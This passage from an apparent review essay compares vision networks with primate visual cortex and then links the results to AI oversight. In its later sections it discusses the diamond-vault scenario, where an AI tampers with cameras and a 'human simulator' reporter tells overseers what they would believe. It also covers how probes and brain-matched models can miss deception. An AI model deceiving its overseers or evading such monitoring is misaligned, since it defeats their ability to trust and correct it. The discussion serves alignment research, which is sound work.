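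Making networks more capable in the usual ways may widen the gap. In a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reported that increasing a network's capacity and optimising it for a single task raised the forward score but lowered the reverse score. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both. If this holds generally, forward scores do not measure all that changes as networks grow, because a larger network could keep everything it shares with the brain and add much that it does not share without lowering its forward score.

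### Which units predict behaviour?

The unpredictable units might play a part in how the network sorts objects, or they might be irrelevant to it. To investigate, Muzellec and Kar compared the 10 per cent of units that IT predicted best with the 10 per cent it predicted worst. They also had 80 people do the same 45 discriminations. The best-predicted units were significantly better at predicting how well people and macaques told the objects apart, and this held across object categories.

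Similarly, the neurons in one monkey's IT that were best predicted from the other monkey's IT were also better at predicting human behaviour. Some neurons are evidently more typical of their species than others, so brains, like networks, have a mixture of shared and unshared units.

York University quotes Kar as concluding that networks solve visual tasks partly by internal strategies that the brain may not use. The behavioural result shows only that the unpredictable units predict primate behaviour poorly, and a network might barely use those units in its own decisions. Testing this would require removing them and seeing whether the network's answers change, which is Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept.

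The match also depends on what the monkey is doing during the recording. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from 155 reliable sites in one macaque and 109 in another while the animals either passively viewed the 1,320 images or had to identify the object. The 38 networks tested predicted IT responses slightly less well during the task than during passive viewing, even though they had been trained to recognise objects. Reverse scores showed no clear overall difference. In both directions, the drop during the task was larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds.

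IT activity recorded during the task also better predicted which images the monkeys would get right. People use concepts to do things, so networks may be worst at matching the activity that matters most for shared use of concepts. Fide and colleagues call the differences modest, though, and still consider passive recordings useful for large comparisons.

### Narrowing the gap by simplifying the network

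Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether changing the geometry of a network's representations could reduce the gap. They ranked the directions in a layer's activity by how much they vary. In many systems, the variance of the i-th direction is roughly proportional to

i^(−α),

where α describes how quickly the variance falls off. With α at 0.5, the tenth direction has 32 per cent of the variance of the first. With α at 1.5, it has 3 per cent, so a few strong directions dominate.

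The team trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. To the usual training error they added a penalty

λ × |α − target|,

which pushes α towards a chosen value. A larger λ pushes harder. They used no brain data in training. Afterwards they measured both scores with recordings from 168 macaque IT sites and 3,200 images, averaging the responses over 50 showings.

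In the networks with the steepest fall-off, the reverse score rose from 12 to 29 per cent. A combined score rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. If F is the forward score and R the reverse score, the combined score is

2FR / (F + R),

which is high only when both are high. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of this kind of network.

However, part of the narrowing came from a worse forward score, meaning that the steeper networks explained less of what IT neurons do. Kostousov and colleagues describe this reduction as modest, but their other figures suggest that it was substantial. A combined score of 31 and a reverse score of 29 imply a forward score of about 33 per cent. The same calculation for the original network gives well above 40 per cent, though rounding makes it hard to be more exact.

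The scores also kept improving after α passed 1, the approximate value that earlier research found in visual cortex. If they improved because the networks' geometry was becoming more like the brain's, they should have been best near 1. A simpler explanation is that the steeper networks had fewer effective dimensions, so there was less to predict from the neurons. As an extreme example, a network that represented only whether a picture contains a face could get a nearly perfect reverse score, because IT carries that information. It would have almost no unshared features, yet it would be a very poor model of IT.

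Both scores are therefore needed, and neither a high reverse score nor a small gap is good evidence on its own. The experiment also covered only one network design, one layer and one set of recordings, as Kostousov and colleagues acknowledge.

### Relations between brain areas

These tests all compare a network layer with one brain area at a time. Höfling and colleagues add a test called alignment pattern analysis, which examines how that area relates to the rest of the visual system.

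They start with one person's V1 and measure how well it matches each of the 19 areas in a second person. It should match the second person's V1 best, V2 rather well and more distant areas less well. The list of 19 scores is V1's alignment pattern. They then make the same kind of list for the network layer that best matches V1, and correlate the two lists. Here is an invented example with three areas:

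| Compared with a person's areas | V1 | V4 | Rear of IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The two networks match V1 equally well, so an ordinary V1 leaderboard would show a tie. But network A's pattern of scores has a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the brain's, while network B's has a correlation of −0.37 because B matches IT even better than V1. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a network could have a perfect pattern and still match poorly everywhere. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to do well on both the pattern and the overall level.

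The patterns were very stable from person to person. With RSA as the measure, an individual's pattern typically correlated with other people's at 0.91 for V1, 0.80 for the fusiform face complex and 0.68 for V4. No network reached the level of agreement found between brains. Networks that had tied on the ordinary score often had quite different patterns, and requiring a brain-like pattern sharply reduced the number of candidate networks for most areas. This requirement ruled out the V-JEPA networks for most areas, although they had the highest scores overall.

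The team also compared the patterns with an independent map of the brain's wiring, based on scans of 1,065 people. The two agreed better than chance in six areas, including V1, V2 and V3, but not in V4 or the later ventral areas, which matter most for object categories. The patterns in those areas still recur across people, so they are no less reliable as a standard, but the comparison doesn't show what produces them.

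The choice of layer may also have made some networks look worse. Höfling and colleagues chose the layer with the best ordinary score for each area, and a different layer might have had a more brain-like pattern. A network that needs one layer to match V1 and another to reproduce V1's relations still lacks a good counterpart of V1, but it fails less completely than the single-layer result suggests.

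### What a failed test can mean

None of these failures shows directly that a network has different concepts. Limited recordings alone could produce much of the gap in reverse scores. Suppose a network and a monkey's IT both represent the same 1,000 independent properties, each with the same variance. The network can predict every recorded neuron perfectly, so the forward score is 100 per cent. But 288 recording sites can capture at most 288 independent directions, so they can explain no more than 28.8 per cent of the network's variance on average. The reverse score is therefore below 29 per cent even though the two systems represent the same properties.

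Comparing two monkeys doesn't rule this out, because both contribute a small sample of neurons and neither has an advantage. Real networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions than this example assumes, which makes the limit less severe. Thobani and colleagues list the effect of recording only some of the neurons as a question for future work. Researchers could test it by using 288 random units from a second copy of the network to predict the first copy. If those units did no better than IT, the low reverse score would be weak evidence about the brain. Researchers could also check whether reverse scores keep rising as they record from more sites.

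Noise in the neurons also makes prediction harder. But it is a less convincing explanation for the low scores that Kostousov and colleagues found, because they averaged the responses to 50 showings of each image, kept only reliable sites and corrected for the remaining noise.

A linear map can also make similar systems look different. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starting points. In the middle layers, a linear map between two copies was accurate just before the activation function but only moderately accurate after it. A map that took the activation function into account was substantially more accurate. The copies had learned much the same thing, and the linear map understated how much they agreed.

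Some of the mismatch may come from the way networks arrange their features. Neighbouring neurons in visual cortex tend to respond to similar things, while most networks have no comparable layout. Thobani and colleagues tested networks trained with an added pressure for nearby units to respond alike. These networks predicted brain responses about as well as ordinary networks did. There was a clear difference when brain responses were used to predict the networks' responses, and networks trained with moderate pressure were predicted best. The regressions don't use the units' positions, so the pressure must have changed what the units respond to, perhaps by discouraging features that no neighbouring unit shares.

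The layout of information matters even more for the pattern test. The brain spreads its processing over separate areas, whereas each layer of a transformer passes on its input along with whatever it adds. One layer can therefore carry both the edges that V1 responds to and the categories that IT separates. That layer would match both areas but fail to reproduce the pattern of either. The failure would reflect where the network keeps information, and the network might still sort animals from vehicles just as a person does.

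The remaining possibility is that networks really have features that brains lack. This is plausible, since Mahner and colleagues found many network dimensions that people could not interpret. But a network with extra features can still share our concepts, just as a birdwatcher who has hundreds of categories that most people lack can still use the word "bird" the way they do. Extra features become a problem when they affect how the network applies a concept we thought we shared, as when it relies on a watermark to identify an object.

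Reverse prediction can help find candidates for such features, which forward prediction cannot do. If a network had learned to detect a kind of camera tampering that people can't see, IT neurons would probably fail to predict the units involved. But they would also fail to predict units that respond to meaningless pixel patterns, and units whose counterparts in the brain the electrodes didn't reach. So someone would still have to change the poorly predicted units and check whether the network's decisions change.

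## Does the match survive unusual and optimised images?

Changing an image is easier than changing a network's units, and it can also show which properties the network relies on. Most of the comparisons so far used photographs or realistic pictures of objects, and systems that rely on different properties can give similar results on such images. A photographed cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so more such photographs won't distinguish a system that uses only shape from one that uses only texture. To find out which property a system uses, researchers have to make pictures in which the two conflict.

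### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made such pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the texture of another. If aᵢ(p) is the activation of feature i at position p in a convolutional layer, the method calculates, for every pair of features,

Gᵢⱼ = the sum over all positions p of aᵢ(p) × aⱼ(p).

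The table of these sums, known as a Gram matrix, records which features tend to occur in the same place, but not where they occur. If you cut a picture into large tiles and shuffle them, its Gram matrix hardly changes. A computer adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its Gram matrices match those of, say, elephant skin, while keeping the activations it produces in a later layer close to those of a photograph of a cat. The finished picture shows the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

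People and networks then sorted these cue-conflict images into 16 categories. The team used only objects and textures that all four of its networks classified correctly in the original pictures, so the networks could recognise either cue by itself. People nearly always went by shape. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture in 57.1 to 82.8 per cent of cases, depending on their design.

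Geirhos and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They rendered the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. It chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The architecture could evidently learn to use shape, but texture had been enough to classify ordinary photographs. Increasing scale also raises the share of shape choices. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported 87 per cent for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, compared with about 96 per cent for people.

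These percentages, which make the gap look almost closed, leave out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that names the shape in 9 trials out of 100, the texture in 1 and something else in 90 has a shape bias of 90 per cent. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that five top-performing networks got the shape right in 35 per cent of trials and the texture right in 27 per cent when the pictures gave only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture. Their texture bias was therefore 44 per cent (27/62), which looks balanced even though they got neither right in more than a third of trials.

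People asked to name the shape were right 87 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters told people which cue to report, but for the networks they measured the probability given to each cue. But people's score for shape alone was well above the networks' score for shape and texture combined, so the instructions can't account for the gap.

### Recognising the whole from its parts

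A better test measures how well a network recognises shape without setting shape against texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. A network that only added up evidence from separate patches would give both pictures the same answer and score zero.

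The 86 networks tested varied widely. The best were recent transformers that had learned without labels or from images paired with text, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Their performance collapsed when the experimenters stopped distant patches from influencing each other, which is good evidence that these networks combine parts across the whole picture. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues use the anagrams to study how this ability develops from layer to layer. Yet DINOv2 was among the networks that matched human brain scans of inanimate objects no better than AlexNet did, so a network can get much better at something people do without its match to those scans improving.

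Networks still struggle with pictures that have even less detail. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people.

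This is consistent with the anagram results. The patches in an anagram still contain eyes, fur and shading, so a network may be able to combine familiar parts but fail when the image contains only an edge.

A similar gap between people and networks appears when outlines are broken. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented black-and-white pictures of objects from 12 categories, including bananas and shovels. People have to join the fragments into a contour to see the object. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate when the outlines were badly broken up, while most networks scored close to chance. Only networks trained on billions of images began to approach human performance.

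### Is texture what networks and brains share?

Networks are much worse than people at using shape, so it is puzzling that they predict activity in the visual brain as well as they do. One explanation is that the predictions depend mostly on texture. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They ran networks on textured versions of their pictures, which kept the local patterns but not the overall arrangement. Activations from these versions predicted people's responses to the original pictures as well as activations from the originals did. This means the arrangement of the parts, which people need to tell the wolf from the elephant, added nothing to the prediction.

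EEG blurs together signals from large areas of cortex, so it could miss a small region that represents whole shapes. The title of *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) makes a broader claim about human visual processing. The paper challenges the common view that accurate predictions are evidence of shared computations for recognising objects, and points out that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict brain responses better. Reliance on texture would help to explain this, because a network that improved at recognising whole shapes would gain little on a brain score that depended mostly on local patterns.

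Texture may also play a larger part in the brain than people's choices suggest. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a bias towards texture in recordings from macaque IT, using new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. An earlier section described IT recordings in which shape explained the grouping of objects better than category did, but that study did not compare shape with texture, so both results can be right. If they are, people's strong preference for shape must come partly from how the rest of the brain uses IT's activity, or from neurons that these recordings missed. A network could then match IT well and still classify images by texture where people would go by shape.

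Even the agreement about texture may be superficial. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used Gram matrices to measure which textures a range of networks represent as similar, and compared the results with human perception. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did not have more human-like texture representations. So a network's texture features may contain the information needed to predict the brain (shared information) without grouping textures as people do (shared similarity).

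### Small changes that add up

Experimenters used the images described so far to test for differences they already suspected. Optimisation can find differences that nobody has thought of. A computer starts with an image, calculates how changing each pixel would affect some quantity inside a network, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise or lower that quantity.

In the adversarial attacks described earlier, that quantity is the network's confidence in the right answer, and the altered images are called adversarial examples. Tiny changes are enough because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose a network's preference for "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in an image, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that favours "dog" shifts the sum by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size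 mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.004. Real networks are more complex, but their response to small changes is close enough to linear for this to work.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that adversarial examples often exploit real information about image categories. They changed training pictures slightly so that a network gave each one a wrong label, then trained a new network from scratch on the changed pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the slight changes must have carried information about the categories. This is some of the clearest evidence that a network can classify successfully by properties that people can't see.

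Optimised images can fool primates too. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), researchers designed changes that moved both people's categorisations and the responses of monkeys' neurons towards a chosen category. These changes were much smaller than the random noise needed to disrupt recognition, though larger than those that fool an ordinary network. Part of the difference between brains and networks is therefore how large a change it takes to fool them.

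### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to a person but changes the network's response. A model metamer looks very different from the original to a person but produces almost the same activity in the network. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths.

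In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023) started with noise and adjusted it to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where x is a natural image, x′ is the new one and f gives the activations in a chosen layer. The solution isn't unique, because each layer discards some information. If a layer only added two pixel values together, (3, 1) and (1, 3) would be metamers, and so would (100, −96). Ignoring some differences is necessary for recognition, since a cat is still a cat in dimmer light. Metamers reveal whether a network ignores the same differences as people do.

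The match mostly does not survive. Metamers are images optimised to produce the same activity in a network layer as an original picture. Those from early layers looked like the original to people, but people usually couldn't recognise those from the late layers of standard networks. Other networks often couldn't recognise them either, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. This is a problem for claims that networks converge, because those claims rest mainly on what networks represent and not on what they discard. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not remove the problem. Networks that predicted the brain better did not necessarily have more recognisable metamers.

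Metamers can be far stranger than any image a network will encounter in use, and nobody can run the same optimisation on a person's whole visual system to see how strange human metamers would be to a network. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, gave more favourable results. People and networks agreed well on higher-level image features, but their lower-level processing did not match. One possible cause of the mismatch is the design of ResNet-50, whose first-layer filters each cover only 7 by 7 pixels and so miss coarse patterns.

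### Making the models disagree

Metamers and adversarial examples test one network at a time, while controversial stimuli compare several. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, explained their use in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (August 2026), which accompanied a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. If people and all the models read ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, accuracy can't show which model works most like a person. So the experimenter creates an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and asks people what they see.

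In simplified form, the computer adjusts the image to maximise the smaller of two numbers, the first model's probability for "3" and the second's for "7". If these are 0.99 and 0.20, the score is 0.20, so a high score requires both probabilities to be high. If both reach 0.95 and most people see a 3, the second model is wrong about this image. If people see neither digit, both models are wrong. The experimenter doesn't need to decide the right answer in advance.

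Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used this method to compare networks on digits and on small photographs of objects. Most networks learn only to assign labels. Networks that also learn what images of each category look like as a whole predicted people's judgements better. No network fully explained the judgements, and since the method can only rank the models that researchers include, the best of them may still work quite differently from a person.

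### Setting a neuron to a chosen rate

Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues at Harvard applied the same reasoning to individual neurons in monkeys, as they describe in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026). They chose leading networks that predicted neurons' responses to images about equally well. They used each network to create series of images intended to make a given neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far beyond its usual range, and recorded the neurons with electrodes while the monkeys viewed the images. The networks performed very differently on this test.

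According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), networks that failed to control the neurons tended to add fine, rapidly alternating detail to images, which had little effect on the neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would work.

The explanation concerns the weights that an encoding model gives to a network's features. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a weight of 1. A fine-grained feature has no effect on it, but the fitted model gives that feature a weight of 3. In natural images the coarse feature has a variance of 1 and the fine one only 0.001. The mistake adds an error variance of 3² × 0.001, or 0.009, so the model still explains 99 per cent of the neuron's variation.

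Suppose someone uses the model to raise the neuron's firing by 10 spikes per second. According to the model, the smallest feature change that would do this is +1 for the coarse feature and +3 for the fine one, since 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The real neuron responds only to the coarse feature, so it fires just 1 spike per second faster. But if a better model makes an image by raising the coarse feature by 10 and leaving the fine one alone, the faulty model correctly predicts an increase of 10. A network can therefore fail to control a neuron but still accurately predict its response to other networks' images.

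Control is a much stricter test than prediction because it exposes mistakes about properties that hardly vary in natural photographs. It also tests the network and the fitted weights together. In the example, the network has exactly the feature the neuron responds to, and only the weights are wrong. A failure is therefore good evidence against the combined model but doesn't prove that the network lacks the right features.

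### Will better training remove the failures?

Some researchers had drawn up a long list of such failures before most of these results appeared. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argued that benchmarks based on uncontrolled sets of images had hidden them. In the studies they collected, networks

- relied on texture and local details where people use overall shape, and ignored relations between an object's parts
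- gave wrong answers after tiny adversarial changes, and coped badly with degraded or deformed images
- did not distinguish an object's boundaries from its surfaces
- showed no "uncrowding", an effect in which adding more shapes around a target can make it easier for people to identify
- could learn arbitrary labels for unstructured images far better than people can
- judged the similarity of three-dimensional objects differently from people
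- had trouble deciding whether two things were the same or different, and with new combinations of familiar properties
- had to classify objects before they could detect and locate them, which people do not.

Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to run controlled experiments instead of relying on leaderboards. *MindSet* (2024) applies that advice in a toolbox for testing networks on key psychological experiments, with materials such as line drawings and silhouettes. It notes that many networks, including some at the top of Brain-Score, classify images mainly by features other than shape.

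Many of the scientists who commented on the paper accepted the failures but disagreed about what they meant. De Vries and colleagues expected the failures to be "predominantly temporary". Hermann and colleagues, and separately Linsley and Serre, blamed the training, since people don't learn to see by sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. If similar pressures produce similar concepts, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis holds, more human-like training should help. Golan and colleagues added that no list of failures could refute neural networks in general, because a large enough network can implement almost any theory of vision. Moshe Gur, by contrast, argued that networks differ too much from the visual system for any such repair to work.

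Other results, some older than this debate, support the optimists on several points. Training on repainted photographs and using larger networks greatly increased how much networks relied on shape in cue-conflict images. Training on billions of pictures helped them recognise broken outlines, and recent transformers can solve many visual anagrams. AligNet made networks' groupings more human-like. These gains are too large and too varied for Gur's view to be right about all the listed failures.

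It is less clear whether fixing one of these weaknesses fixes the others. A network can have a nearly human shape bias and still do poorly on anagrams, because it can rely on small pieces of outline rather than patches of fur without combining the outline into a whole shape. In 2026, more than 200 networks of many designs still did worse than people on silhouettes. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will remain biased towards texture however much data they are trained on, and that only new architectures can relate distant parts of an image. The success of transformers on anagrams fits this view, but those transformers were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. The retrained ResNet-50 also shows that changing the data alone can change a convolutional network's choices a good deal.

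Adversarial examples have been the hardest failure to remove. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a classifier inspired by the way a moving eye sees the same object at many levels of detail. The classifier receives several copies of a picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, with some noise added. It then combines predictions from several of its layers so that no single layer decides the answer. A faint pattern that fools the sharp copy largely disappears in the coarse ones, so an attacker has to change the picture at every scale. Attacks on this classifier often added parts of the target object that people could recognise. On a standard test with 100 categories, the classifier was right about 48 per cent of the time under attack, which was among the best results reported.

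If all of a network's remaining mistakes looked like this, a person could often see why it had made them. But Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) soon found that the added noise and the way of combining layers had mainly made good attacks harder to find. Attacks adapted to the defence removed most of the reported robustness. The interpretable errors were real, but they came from the weaker attacks.

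## What can these findings show about ontology mismatch?

If people can't always see why a network went wrong, they might try to train it to answer questions about the information it encodes. For the guarded diamond, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened. They would hope that it also answered correctly when a stronger AI did things nobody could follow.

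### Two reporters that give the same answers

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* looks up the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. When people can label a case correctly, what they believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answer and have the same training error. They differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters most.

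Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the trainers label 1,000 clips and get three wrong. The human simulator's answers match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator's match only 997, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how the two reporters work that training could penalise. One candidate is complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people form beliefs, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to ours. In an invented example, a model of human belief takes a million bits to specify, and the translator has to find 500 human concepts. If the predictor already has something close to each concept, 100 bits might be enough to locate each one, and the dictionary takes 50,000 bits. If the predictor represents only atoms, each concept might take 10,000 bits to build up.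 The dictionary then takes 5 million bits, and a penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

The clearest reason for overseers to care whether networks share our concepts is that shared concepts would make the honest reporter easier to find through training, though they wouldn't make a system honest.

A penalty on computation has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues consider it more hopeful. It could favor the translator, which can reuse the predictor's computation, over the simulator, which has to compute a person's beliefs from scratch. But those beliefs may be easy to compute in the training cases, and a large predictor may take a lot of computation to translate.

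They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished. The predictor can compute that a robber will take the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the translator should be able to answer sooner. This fails too if a clever robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice, because the predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe.

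### How much depends on shared concepts?

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes what he would expect if his natural abstraction hypothesis were badly wrong. In his simplified version, nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the terms in which a superhuman AI models the world. We could not give the AI our values. We also could not make it follow instructions reliably, because the words would have no faithful counterpart inside it. Researchers who studied its internal activity would find only rough correlations that broke down in new situations. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. If the hypothesis is right, most human concepts have a fairly short translation, and all of these approaches might still work.

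He gives the pessimistic case a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. He attributes this case to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that the inside of the language model GPT-3 was very likely "incredibly alien".

In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a system might lack if it never experiences effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

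He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect current training methods to do that either. So neither of them thinks that shared concepts would be enough.

The evidence from vision can hardly settle the rest of the dispute, because it mostly concerns concepts for which both men expect some overlap between networks and humans. The middle of Wentworth's range gives a 15 per cent probability that Yudkowsky is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overlap found for everyday objects had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if Wentworth is right and an 85 per cent chance if Yudkowsky is. By Bayes' rule, finding it lowers the probability that Yudkowsky is right only to about 14 per cent. A similar experiment on "harm" or "easy to understand" could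 change that probability much more.

### A thousand scenes in the vault

Even when a network has the concept an overseer wants, a test may detect a similar one instead. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 scenes from the vault to train a probe to detect the diamond. In 990 of them, the diamond looks present exactly when it is present. In the other ten, a thief has replaced it with a convincing fake. If the probe learns to detect perfectly whether the diamond looks present, it will be right in 99 per cent of the scenes but wrong in all ten with a fake, which are the ones that matter to the overseer.

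Comparing similarities hardly helps. One system might represent only "looks present" and another only "is present". In each system, two scenes have a dissimilarity of 0 if the feature has the same value in both and 1 if it doesn't. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of scenes. A pair's dissimilarity differs between the systems only if exactly one of its scenes is among the ten, which is true of 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs, or about 2 per cent. (If both scenes are among the ten, the feature changes in both, so the pair's dissimilarity stays the same.) If the diamond looks present in half of the scenes, the two RDMs have a correlation of 0.96. The noise in a brain scan could easily hide such a small difference.

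A researcher who tests only 100 of the scenes, picked at random, has a 35 per cent chance of getting none of the ten fakes and so missing the problem. If people label all 1,000 scenes by looking at them, they will mark every fake as a real diamond, so a probe that detects real diamonds would score 99 per cent and one that detects appearances would score 100.

Brain recordings wouldn't correct those labels, because when a fake diamond fools someone, their visual cortex presumably responds much as it would to a real one. A network that perfectly matched those recordings would therefore group the fake with the real diamonds. So when people can't see the relevant fact, a close match to an observer's brain may favour the human simulator over the honest reporter.

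*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes a related argument about trees. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can pass. A model trained to predict what people say or do gains from copying that procedure, including its errors. It gains much less from the concept of "really a tree", which may not be well defined because it depends on how people would refine their idea of a tree if they learned more biology. Human feedback doesn't force the model to learn the difference, because people would also approve of a convincing papier-mâché tree. In the post's optimistic case, "really a tree" also helps the model predict the world, so the model would contain the concept for researchers to find. The post predicts that this case will become less likely as models surpass people.

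The researcher can do better by creating cases in which appearances are misleading, as other researchers do with images that have the shape of one object and the texture of another. With 500 real diamonds and 500 good fakes, the appearance probe would score only 50 per cent. But people can create only the deceptions they know how to produce, and a capable AI might find others.

### From a high score to a readable system

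The argument that high brain alignment will let overseers read a system depends on five steps. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right would be only 33 per cent. For some of the steps, the chance is much lower than 80 per cent.

The match has to hold for images beyond those tested. That is a fairly safe assumption for new photographs of the same kind, since researchers normally score networks on images they held back. But the match fails for many optimised images, as described in the previous section. This matters for the vault, where the AI's search for good-looking footage could turn up images unlike any in a test set. Ordinary but unexpected scenes can also break the match. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give the example of a vision system that labelled a cow on sand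 as a camel because it relied too much on the background. They call such mistakes "alien errors" and argue that correcting them one at a time would never end.

Similar geometry is evidence of shared concepts only if it also comes from the same properties. Networks that read a single pixel matched human IT as well as a normal network did, and VGG-16's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension had high values for some images of cages. An overseer should therefore treat a dimension's name as a guess and look for cases where the network's activity doesn't match the named property.

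The network must then use the information that a probe finds. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. For each of several strategic themes, they found a direction in the network's activity that indicated the theme, and then moved the activity slightly that way. If z is the original activity in a layer and v is the direction, the new activity is

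(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v,

where α and β set the size of the change. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the directions that had best identified their theme in positions not used to find them. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the change affected what the program did. It shows that the network responds to the direction, though, and not how much the network normally depends on it. Removing the concept would be a natural further test, but Mineault and colleagues point out that removing the units involved in an unwanted behaviour often fails to stop it, because other parts of the network do the same job.

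Hardly any evidence supports extending these findings from objects to concepts such as harm or deception. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt to fine-tune large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, which found no effect, perhaps because there was too little data. Extending the findings may also be hard because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A film of a lie and a film of an honest mistake could be identical, so comparing responses to pictures cannot test whether a network separates the two.

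Finally, the results have to hold for frontier systems. Most of the networks in these studies learned from still images, often to name the object shown. The systems that most need oversight also work with language, make plans and carry out long tasks, and their developers train them partly by rewarding results. Overseers also can't count on systems becoming more like us as they become more capable, since vision networks' match to the brain levels off as they improve. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine visual Brain-Score datasets had stayed flat for six years. They suggest that the networks may be too alike, or the scores too noisy or too crude, to tell the networks apart. The plateau is therefore only weak evidence that networks and brains are becoming less alike, and no evidence that they are becoming more so.

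### Concepts that people lack

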